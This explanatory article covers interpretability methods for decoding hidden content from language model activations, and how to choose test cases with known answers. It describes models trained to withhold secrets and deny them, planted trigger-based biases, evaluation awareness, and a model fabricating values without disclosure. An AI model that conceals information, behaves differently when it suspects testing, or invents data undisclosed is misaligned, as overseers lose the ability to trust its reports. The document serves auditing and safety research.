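# Decoding hidden content from language model activations and grading the results

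## What activations are and what it means to decode them

A language model turns text into numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate numbers are its activations. Decoding an activation means turning it into words, or into an answer to a question, that a person can read and check. Researchers do this because activations can contain information that the output leaves out, such as a word the model was trained to withhold, a sign that it has classified the prompt as a likely test, or a fact it fails to produce when asked. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. Much of it comes from AI safety research, where the concern is that a model may conceal something.

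In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it. No copy revealed its word when the researchers asked for it. The researchers then translated the activations of the copy whose word was "smile", layer by layer, into guesses about the next word. "Smile" rose to a high probability around layers 30 to 37, in sentences where the model never wrote it. They also listed the five most likely words at layer 32 for each of ten prompts. For 75% of the copies, the secret word appeared in at least one of the ten lists.

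### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

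Real lists run to thousands of numbers, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a toy model is partway through a hint, and its activation at the word "the" is

(0.2, −1.1, 0.5, 0.0).

The next layer reads this list and adds (0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.9) to it. One layer up, the activation is therefore

(0.3, −0.8, 0.3, 0.9).

Suppose the unembedding matrix has the row (0, −1, 0, 2) for "smile" and the row (1, 1, 1, 0) for "table". A word's score is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the matching entry in the activation. The layer raises the score for "smile" from 1.1 to 2.6, while the score for "table" only moves from −0.4 to −0.2. "Smile" corresponds to a direction, which is a particular weighting of the entries rather than any single entry, and the layer has moved the activation along that direction. Cywiński and colleagues read their Taboo models in much this way,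 by applying the unembedding matrix early, to the activation from a middle layer.

A reader is any method or model that turns an activation into words or an answer. The target model is the model whose activations are read, and the decoded output is what the reader produces.

### Decodable, represented, used

If a reader can decode something from an activation, it takes further evidence to show that the model represents it, and more again to show that it explains what the model did. Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier with brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argued that the "decoder's dictum" is false, using that name for the rule that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of neural activity represents.

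Information is decodable if the activation carries any of it, meaning that some reader, with no limit on its power, could recover it better than chance. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) expresses this minimal condition as mutual information above zero, where I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z). H measures how uncertain a quantity is, so the formula gives how much knowing the fact z reduces uncertainty about the internal state R. Knowing R reduces uncertainty about z by the same amount.

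The model represents the information when the activation contains it already computed, in a format that later layers could read. Researchers usually test for this with a linear reader, which only weights and adds the activation's entries, because they assume later layers could do at least that much. The model uses the information when changing it in the activation changes the model's behaviour to match.

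These definitions follow three levels that *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) drew from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science: information, usable information, and information in use. The paper leaves open which level should be called "representation", whereas Yetman includes use in his definition. He gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it but does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. The choice of which level to call "representation" is partly a matter of convention, but which of the claims an experiment supports depends on its evidence.

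The eye shows how information can be decodable without being represented. The signals that leave the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but as Baker and colleagues explain, they need much more processing before a simple reader could tell what it is. Language models are an extreme case. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models two different prompts s and s′ almost surely produce different activations at the last token:

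s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s) ≠ r(s′), with probability one over the random starting weights.

Training by gradient descent preserves this property, and no two prompts produced the same activation in billions of comparisons on six real models. That one activation therefore identifies the whole prompt, and anything that follows from the prompt is decodable in principle. If the prompt contains a 300-digit product of two primes, the activation determines both primes, whether or not the model has factored the number. A strong enough reader could recover the number from the activation and factor it.

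An activation can also contain usable information that the model doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where a model chose the wrong candidate answer, a linear reader of the final layer still picked the right one 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance. This suggests that the model didn't use the information, though the right answer may have influenced the output without determining it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, using a reader that tells true statements from false ones. They removed directions from the activation and counted how often the model's true-or-false answer flipped. Removing directions that mattered to both the reader and the model flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for directions that mattered mainly to the reader and 1% for random ones.

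A model may use information even when a reader fails to decode it from the activations. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a simple reader recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, even though swapping those activations flipped the model's answer.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". They used one model to turn Claude's activation at the line break into a text description, which mentioned a rabbit. They then changed the rabbit to a mouse, used a second model to convert both the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then tended to end its second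 line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, but it links the decoded plan to the rhyme, which reading the description alone could not do.

### Reading with labels and without

The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to activations. For an activation h, a linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W is a set of weights, b is an offset and g turns the total into a prediction such as a probability. Take the toy activation (0.3, −0.8, 0.3, 0.9) again, with weights (0, −1, 0, 1) and an offset of −1. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, which the usual choice of g converts into a probability of about 0.67.

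In supervised probing, a researcher finds good weights using many activations, each labeled for whether the property is present. This works well for properties such as part of speech or sentiment, where labels are easy to get. Even then, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a probe with high accuracy may be detecting information that is left over from earlier processing and not used later in the model.

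There are no labels for the content people most want to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines strategic deception, defined as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Labeling a transcript as deceptive in this sense means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. One example in the paper is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Its answers are false, but it may only be carrying out a trained reflex, much as an opossum plays dead, without aiming to change what Alice believes. A model told to play a liar raises a similar doubt. A probe trained on such examples might detect the reflex or the role-play, and nobody has the confidently labeled examples of real scheming needed to test whether it detects that too.

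Label-free readers avoid part of this problem. Any training signal they need comes from the model's own vocabulary, the logical consistency of its answers, or the requirement that a description be good enough to rebuild the activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for these readers on the grounds that supervised ones can train only where researchers already know the ground truth, and must then generalise from a narrow set of examples. But researchers still need cases with known answers to check a reader trained without labels.

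### Kinds of hidden content

Researchers can plant a secret in a model and then try to decode it, which makes the result easy to score because they already know the secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) describes models trained to hold a secret word, follow a coded instruction, or tailor their advice to the user's gender, and to deny this when asked. The premise is that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it. However, these secrets are artificial, and one learned in a short burst of extra training may not be represented in the activations the way a naturally acquired one is.

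Unspoken beliefs are hidden content that researchers did not plant in the model. The best-studied example is evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that text decoded from Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding actions where the model never voiced it. The rate was below 1% in real conversations. No one can observe the belief itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measurement indirectly. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, decoded suspicion fell or stayed level. This supports using the rates to compare sets of prompts, but not reading 26% as an estimate of how strongly the model suspected it was being tested.

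A model may also know things it cannot report, even when it isn't withholding anything. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this by pairing correct answers with plausible wrong ones and counting how often a scoring method ranked the correct one higher. It compared scores from the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe on its activations, trained on separate questions. On average across three models, the probe ranked the correct answer higher 40% more often in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

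It is unclear how much of its own processing a model can't put into words, but it could be a lot. *Verbalizable Representations* found a small set of representations that a model can put into words, and much more processing that it can't. When these representations were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, and struggled mainly with complex reasoning.

### Where a reader's words come from

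Suppose a reader decodes an activation from a sentence about a woman named Alice and answers that she comes from France. That information may have come from the target model, the sentence, or the reader, which is often a language model itself.

Text inversion means recovering the input text from an activation and answering questions from that text alone. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the text exactly, given the activations at every position in one layer. They try vocabulary tokens in the first position until the resulting activation matches, fix that token, and repeat the process for the next position. If a decoder does something similar and nobody notices, its results will look impressive even though it reports only what the prompt contained.

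Privileged information is information that can be decoded from a model's internals but not from its input or output. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that a reader should recover information of this kind. The Taboo words don't meet this demanding standard, because a separate language model that saw only the hints guessed the word for 95% of the copies, more than were decoded from the activations. Li and colleagues also showed that a reader's answers can come from its own knowledge. They trained a reader, but not the target model, on facts about invented people. The reader still named the right favourite food 45% of the time from the target's activations, which could not have contained it.

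A confabulation is a specific statement in a decoded output that is false or has no support. For example, the reader that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained produced a description of a text about Korean historical records that said the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which it did not mention. Anyone with the text can catch that error, but they can't use the text to check an equally specific statement about the model's reasoning.

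Because readers can produce thousands of outputs, researchers usually score them with a grader, an automated judge that is most often a language model with a fixed prompt. For evaluation awareness, the grader had to separate outputs that refer to a test ("Consistent with swebench task format") from those that only describe the work ("methodically analyzing Django/sentry code"). Two of the researchers scored 186 outputs by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grader classifies outputs as people do, but not whether the outputs are true of the model.

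### The order of work

These difficulties suggest an order for an investigation. Researchers start with a model whose hidden content they already know, because otherwise they can't tell whether a reader is accurate or merely fluent. They then choose a reader and a grader, and compare the grader's scores with human judgement before relying on them. As a control, they put the same questions to a system that sees only the text, to find out how much of the score depended on the activations. If some of it did, they run a causal test, changing the decoded content inside the model and checking for a matching change in behaviour. They audit a model with unknown secrets last, because they have no known answers to check the results against and any trust in the reader has to come from the earlier steps.

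## Choosing test cases where the hidden content is known

A decoding method produces an output for any activation, even when that output is wrong, so researchers first test it on cases where they already know the hidden content. They can train a secret into a model, choose a property of a text that has a recorded label, or add a chosen concept directly to the activations.

A known answer is only useful if the target model holds the content. If the model never learned a secret, a reader's failure to find it is not evidence of how well the reader works. The content should also be hard to get from the model's output, because otherwise a correct answer could come from the output instead of the activations.

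### Models trained to keep a secret

To build the Taboo models, Cywiński and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write training conversations of three to five turns. In these conversations, the user asks for hints or guesses wrongly but never guesses right, which keeps the word out of the data. Each of the 20 copies learned one word, a common noun that fits in a single token. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a hidden property.

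Because the ground truth is a single word, it is easy to score readers and compare them with plain prompting. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer for it ("My secret word is..."), 15% of the copies completed the sentence correctly in at least one of ten attempts. After three turns of the game, 70% did. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to earlier layers, found the word for only 35% of the copies when limited to one guess per prompt instead of five.

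In a later study, Cywiński and colleagues added two other kinds of secret. One model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that people can't easily read. It learned from about 43,000 examples to follow the instruction without writing out the decoded text. The other, based on Gemma 2 9B, learned from 500 first-person questions, such as how much iron the user should eat, with answers that always suit one gender. No example mentions the user's gender, so the model has to infer it. All the models also learned from further examples to refuse when someone asks for the secret.

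The researchers also checked that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, they gave the gender models 400 two-choice questions whose right answers depended on the user's gender. The fine-tuned models scored far higher than the original model, and about as high as the original model with the secret in its prompt.

To compare methods, the researchers gave a small language model, the auditor, one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one method, then had it guess the secret. On ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint, words from the logit lens raised the auditor's success on Taboo from 42% to 84%. For gender, the most helpful output was a set of descriptions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions called features. These descriptions raised success from 52% to 85%. For the coded instruction, a list of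 the vocabulary tokens whose input vectors were closest to the activation helped most, raising the score from 24 to 49. As a control, the researchers extracted lens words from the original model, which had no secret. The auditor's success on Taboo fell to 19% with these words, so the gain came from the fine-tuned model's activations.

The ranking changed when the prompts demanded the secret outright:

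| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| + logit lens words | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| + words closest to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| + feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| + completion of a prewritten answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| + completion of a prewritten user turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

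The scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing gives 50% on gender. For the coded instruction, GPT-4 rated how similar the auditor's best of five guesses was to the real one. Prompting worked best in all three families. The most effective method had the model continue the user's side of the conversation from an opening such as "Yes, it's:". The refusals the model had learned as an assistant apparently carried over less to the user's role.

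On the secret word, though, every method did badly. Training had suppressed the English word so strongly that prewritten openings seldom brought it out, and they worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. The logit lens had dropped from 84% to 4% on the same models solely because the prompts changed. A model can refuse a demand without using its secret, so on many of these prompts the activations probably contained little information about it. A fair test needs prompts that make the model use what it is hiding.

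In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about activations, and it did better than earlier internals-based methods on the demanding prompts. It named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method, and scored 59% against 52% on the coded instruction. That is still far below the 97% from a prewritten user turn. Models with known secrets are therefore good for comparing readers, but they don't show that a reader is needed to extract the secret.

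The Taboo word has another weakness as a test case because the model's hints are meant to give it away. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, built two versions on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba: a cooperative one that gives hints and a strict one that refuses. An activation oracle trained only on the original model recovered the word from 93% of the cooperative models' hints and did less well on the strict models. They also trained oracles on the Taboo models, expecting these oracles to become specialists. On cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, exact recovery was 94% for the ordinary oracle, 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words, and 35% for an oracle trained on a model with the same word. The word could still be decoded inside the oracle that failed to report it. Using the same model organism to train and test a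 reader is therefore risky.

### Knowledge the model cannot report

No one has to train a secret into a model if it already picks up something that it can't put into words. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for properties of a text that help predict the next word but that an assistant has little reason to learn to report. They chose three:

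- the age group of a blog's author (901 posts, three groups)
- the period in which someone wrote a passage from a book (996 excerpts from 1700 to 1920, three periods)
- the native language of a person writing in English (849 essays, nine languages)

The test set excluded texts that gave away the answer. A natural language autoencoder decoded the activations. It is a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description.

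They then asked Qwen3-8B for each property in 32 phrasings, once with the document and once with only the reader's descriptions of activations from a few places in it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every phrasing. Using many phrasings matters because a model that fails on one question may only have misunderstood it. The comparison is also unusually strict, since the same model answers both times and the descriptions ultimately derive entirely from the document.

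However, the labels describe the author rather than what Qwen inferred about the author. If the reader fails to identify an author's age, Qwen may never have inferred it. The reader may also succeed by inferring the age itself from clues in the activation. This is plausible because the reader started as a copy of Qwen and was first trained on descriptions written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A correct answer therefore shows only that the activation contains enough information to infer the property, not that Qwen had inferred it.

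The test also doesn't transfer to stronger models. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the properties much more accurately than Qwen did. A property that a model can report when asked is no longer hidden, so a reader adds little. Bazzani and Mossing expect the test to work for models about as capable as Qwen3-8B. For a stronger model, researchers would have to find new properties and confirm that the model can't report them. Age was the hardest of the three properties for Opus too, which suggests that the text contains limited evidence of age and that even a perfect reader would score low on it.

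### Injected concepts and planted triggers

Researchers have the most control when they put the content into the activation themselves. For each of 58 concepts, Bazzani and Mossing had a model write 64 pairs of contrasting passages, and used the difference in activations between the two sides to get a direction v for the concept. While Qwen read an unrelated document, they changed its activation h at layer 12, at every position, to

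h + α·m·v,

where v has length one, m is the typical size of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. They let the model finish its computation, gave the resulting activations to the reader, and had a grader judge whether the description drifted toward the concept. They left out xylophones, because adding that direction didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. This is a sensible check, since a vector that has no effect on the model may not stand for the concept at all.

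With this method, researchers know the injected concept, its layer and its strength, and can lower the strength until the reader no longer detects it. They can't test whether the reader would detect a concept that the model had arrived at by itself, which may look different or be spread over several layers. The choice of layer can also favour one reader over another. A reader trained on layer 24 reported the injected concepts more reliably when it received activations from layer 12 or 18, closer to the injection. Bazzani and Mossing therefore discount part of the advantage that a reader with access to many layers had on this test.

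Researchers can also plant facts in a model. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 invented biographies and interviews for each of 100 imaginary people, covering facts such as their favourite food and country of origin. They then gave the model only a name and had the reader supply those facts. The answer can't come from the prompt, which rules out text inversion. But the models' knowledge of these facts was fragile. They answered open questions correctly over 80% of the time but scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A reader's low score may partly reflect this fragility.

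A planted trigger makes the hidden content conditional. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, define a quirk as a trigger and a reaction. One of their models brings up submarines whenever the topic is military, and another favours Italian dishes whenever it is food. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in a model that answers medical questions, for example a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Two rates show whether the planting worked:

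r = share of prompts with the trigger that produce the reaction

r_c = share of matched prompts without the trigger that produce it

Showing that the trigger matters requires both a high r and a low r_c, because a model that diagnoses arthritis in everyone would also have a high r. In Szablewski and colleagues' models, the reaction appeared without its trigger in an average of 0.14% of responses.

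Both rates describe behaviour, so they can't show when the quirk is present in the activations, which depends on the prompt. If the prompt contains the trigger, a reader may detect the model's reaction to it. Szablewski and colleagues ran their readers on unrelated prompts, as an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to. A reader that succeeds on those prompts must be detecting a lasting change that training made to the model.

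### The narrow fine-tuning objection

Such marks may make model organisms too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 33 model organisms, six of them Taboo models, and compared each with the model it came from. They ran both on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and, for each of the first five token positions j, computed

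δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the original).

Averaging cancels out whatever differs from passage to passage and leaves what fine-tuning added everywhere. When the researchers translated the averaged differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. A model trained on false facts about baking yielded "Culinary" and "masterful", although the passages had nothing to do with cakes.

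The researchers then gave this material to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's training was about. With five chances to question the models, it identified the broad topic for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind. A reader could therefore do well on narrowly trained models but badly on a model that learned its hidden content during ordinary training.

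Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, because a model trained only on documents about baking can lower its error by favoring baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ with its value in the original model. Prediction got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried, and better on unrelated text in two of them. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that making the same replacement along other directions also worsened prediction, and the result on unrelated text was unclear.

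If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer identify the topic reliably. In one of the three models, however, the false facts weakened along with the traces. Cywiński and colleagues had taken the same precaution in their later study by adding ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material, and Karvonen and colleagues cite this to defend their Taboo and gender results.

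Szablewski and colleagues found the remedy unreliable. They built 61 models from two small base models, using three quirks and seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk could have been easier to read because it was stronger. They then compared versions trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Adding the data clearly lowered an activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

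Other choices had larger effects. Models were usually among the hardest to read when the researchers added the quirk to the base model's original preference training data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. Models were also harder to read when a fresh model learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41% in models trained on it directly. The ranking of training methods also changed from quirk to quirk. The models had about one billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the size of the effects may not carry over, but the results give strong reason to doubt a reader's score on a single version of a single model.

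The objection is strongest against methods that compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Many activation readers use only one model, and auditors of a real system may have no suitable earlier version. For the Italian food quirk, activation oracles scored very differently across training methods when given activation differences, but about the same when given plain activations. However, plain activations also contain a trace. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes that identified a Taboo model's secret word almost perfectly from its responses to unrelated requests. The probes were trained and tested on the same models, so they may have learned to recognise each model rather than its secret word.

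Narrow training can also make hidden content harder to read. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models that follow a hidden decision rule and found that their general chat ability had dropped to 86% of the original model's. Retraining the models on preference pairs repaired much of the damage. The logit lens became most useful for finding the rule where general knowledge and chat ability recovered most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, general knowledge and readability by the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.76. Among the medical models, those with a racial bias were easier to read when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with a gender bias were harder to read when they had kept more of their chat ability. These are only correlations, but they make it unsafe to assume that a more realistic model organism is harder to read.

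The two groups also give conflicting advice. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as the secret will survive. Wang and colleagues advise against it by default, because in all six of their comparisons it made the models' written reasoning easier to tell from the original's, and their medical models had almost no readable trace to remove. They prefer to average the weights of the fine-tuned and original models:

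W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_fine-tuned.

One model's age bias stayed at full strength down to q = 0.8 and became too weak at 0.6, while its medical accuracy moved back toward the original model's. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of damage a model has, and that can be measured before choosing a remedy.

Cases without fine-tuning, such as the tests of age, period and native language and those using injected concepts, avoid the problem. Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken or a record was missing, and kept the runs in which it made up the missing value without disclosing this. The researchers know the value is false but not whether Qwen represents it as false, so a reader that doesn't mention the fabrication may still be right about the model.

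The most practical response is to plant the same secret in several ways, make each version show it equally strongly, and check whether one decoding method still outperforms another across all versions.

### Matching the test case to the hidden content

| Hidden content | Suitable test case | What researchers know | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word the model withholds | Taboo models, preferably including strict ones | The exact word | Longer or more abstract secrets |
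| An instruction or a fact about the user | Coded-instruction and user-gender models | The instruction or gender | Secrets that prompting can't extract |
| Something the model picks up but can't report | Author age, book period, native language | The true label, and that the model fails when asked | Whether the model had drawn the conclusion itself |
| A fact learned in training and absent from the prompt | Biographies of invented people | The fact | Facts that the model stores more robustly |
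| A concept active at a known place | Injected concept vectors | The concept, layer and strength | Concepts that the model arrives at by itself |
| Behaviour that depends on a trigger | Quirk models and medical-bias models, each built in several ways | The trigger, the reaction and both rates | Triggers that emerge in normal training |
| A fabrication the model doesn't admit | Clerical tasks that can't be completed | That the value is invented | Whether the model represents it as invented |
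| The cause of a wrong answer | Multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint | Whether the answer changes without the hint | Causes that researchers can't remove from the prompt |
| A hidden objective | The reward-model-sycophancy model and AuditBench | The trained objective | Objectives that nobody planted |

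## Reading activations as tokens, features or patched prompts

Once researchers have a test case, they need a way to read the model's activations. The methods that take the least compute don't require training a second language model. Most of them use the target model's own output matrix, gradients, or ability to continue a text. Sparse autoencoders need more training, but only of a fairly simple network.

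### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. For an activation h, it computes

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the activation as the model does before its final step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Reading an activation this way takes one matrix multiplication.

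Suppose a model is working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and its whole vocabulary is "spider", "eight" and "the". Its activation at a middle layer is (0.1, 0.2, 1.0), and the rows of W_U are

spider (2, 0, 0), eight (0, 2, 0), the (0, 0, 2).

Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, which softmax converts into 12%, 15% and 73%. The top word is "the".

That reading is correct only if the third entry means the same thing at this layer as it does at the last. Suppose the middle layers use the third entry for spiders, and later layers move that information into the first entry. The logit lens would then multiply the spider value by the wrong row. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises evidence that real models have this problem. Activation statistics differ more between layers that are further apart, and early readouts are unreliable and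 biased towards certain tokens. On some models, including BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens fails entirely.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned correction for each layer while leaving the model itself unchanged:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(A·h + b)).

Training chooses the matrix A and the offset b so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This needs no labels, and in the toy model the correction could learn to move the third entry into the first. But matching the final prediction is the wrong goal for finding hidden content. When this model has "spider" in its activation on a question about legs, its final prediction is "eight", so the correction may learn to output "eight" instead of "spider". Gurnee and colleagues observed that the tuned lens tended to skip to the answer on prompts with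 an unstated intermediate step.

The Jacobian lens and its variants have largely replaced both methods for reading unstated content. The logit lens is still useful as a baseline that needs no training, and it is a reasonable choice for layers close to the output.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations*, in July 2026. It measures how the model's final activations change when an earlier one changes slightly:

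J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h)).

Each entry of the matrix J measures how much one entry of the final activation changes per small change in one entry of the earlier activation. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains, the calculation adds up the effects on the current position and every later one, then averages over many positions in many texts. The activation therefore makes the model more likely to produce a highly ranked word at some point, though not necessarily as the next word.

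In the toy model, suppose the rows of J are (0.5, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2). Multiplying J by the activation gives (1.05, 0.2, 0.2). The scores become 2.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and "spider" now gets 73%. If J left the activation unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens. The two methods agree at the last layer.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) why the J-lens is less likely than a tuned lens to show the results of later computation. A tuned lens learns what usually follows from a concept, including those results. The J-lens uses a slope, which measures the effect of a change too small to trigger the later lookup of how many legs a spider has. Nanda also notes that versions of the J-lens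 restricted to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Most of the measured gain came from counting later tokens.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) asked models to think of a sport without naming it. One wrote about the thud of a boot hitting a sphere, avoiding even the word "ball". At layer 42, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. On questions that take two steps to answer, *MicroLens* (2026) could read the intermediate step from layer 7 with the J-lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens.

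Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) for every entry of the activation and every text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts but found that ten worked almost as well. Nanda's team used 25 short texts for Qwen 3.6 27B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, so the fit took about 128,000 backward passes. For a model with 397 billion parameters, fitting on four texts took about an hour on eight high-end chips. Many users can skip this step because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers ready-made lenses for eight open models, but the lens should match the exact version of the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refitted the available Gemma lens because it came from the base model, not the instruction-tuned one under study.

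### The evidence for a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the content that the lens picks out. They argue that in Claude it works like the shared channel in global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious in the brain. In this account, many specialised systems process information in parallel and outside awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a channel that all these systems can use.

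Each word w has a direction in the activation, v = Jᵀ·W_U[w], where W_U[w] is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. For "spider" in the toy model, the direction is (1, 0, 2). The main experiments swap one word's direction for another's:

h′ = h − c·v_old + c·v_new,

where both directions have been scaled to length one and c is the strength of the old one.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" topped the J-lens list just before the answer. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", Claude said rugby. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer, so the edit must have changed an intermediate step.

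A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. The researchers made the same swap of "France" for "China" in four prompts, which asked for the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If it kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap should have changed one answer at most.

Other behaviour didn't depend on the J-space. After Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers deleted the strongest J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still classified sentiment and pulled facts from a passage about as well as before. However, its multi-step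 reasoning fell to near zero, and its summaries and rhyming verse became worse than those of a much smaller model.

Claude could also put content into the J-space when asked. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" at later layers, and the written output contained neither word.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations and holds roughly 25 word concepts at once. In some parts of the network, about 100 times as many components read from or write to its directions as ordinary directions. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory, note that people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The gap may be smaller because several words can describe one idea, and a later analysis found about six distinct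 ideas at a time. Dehaene and Naccache also look for "ignition", an abrupt, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, and think the paper has not fully demonstrated it.

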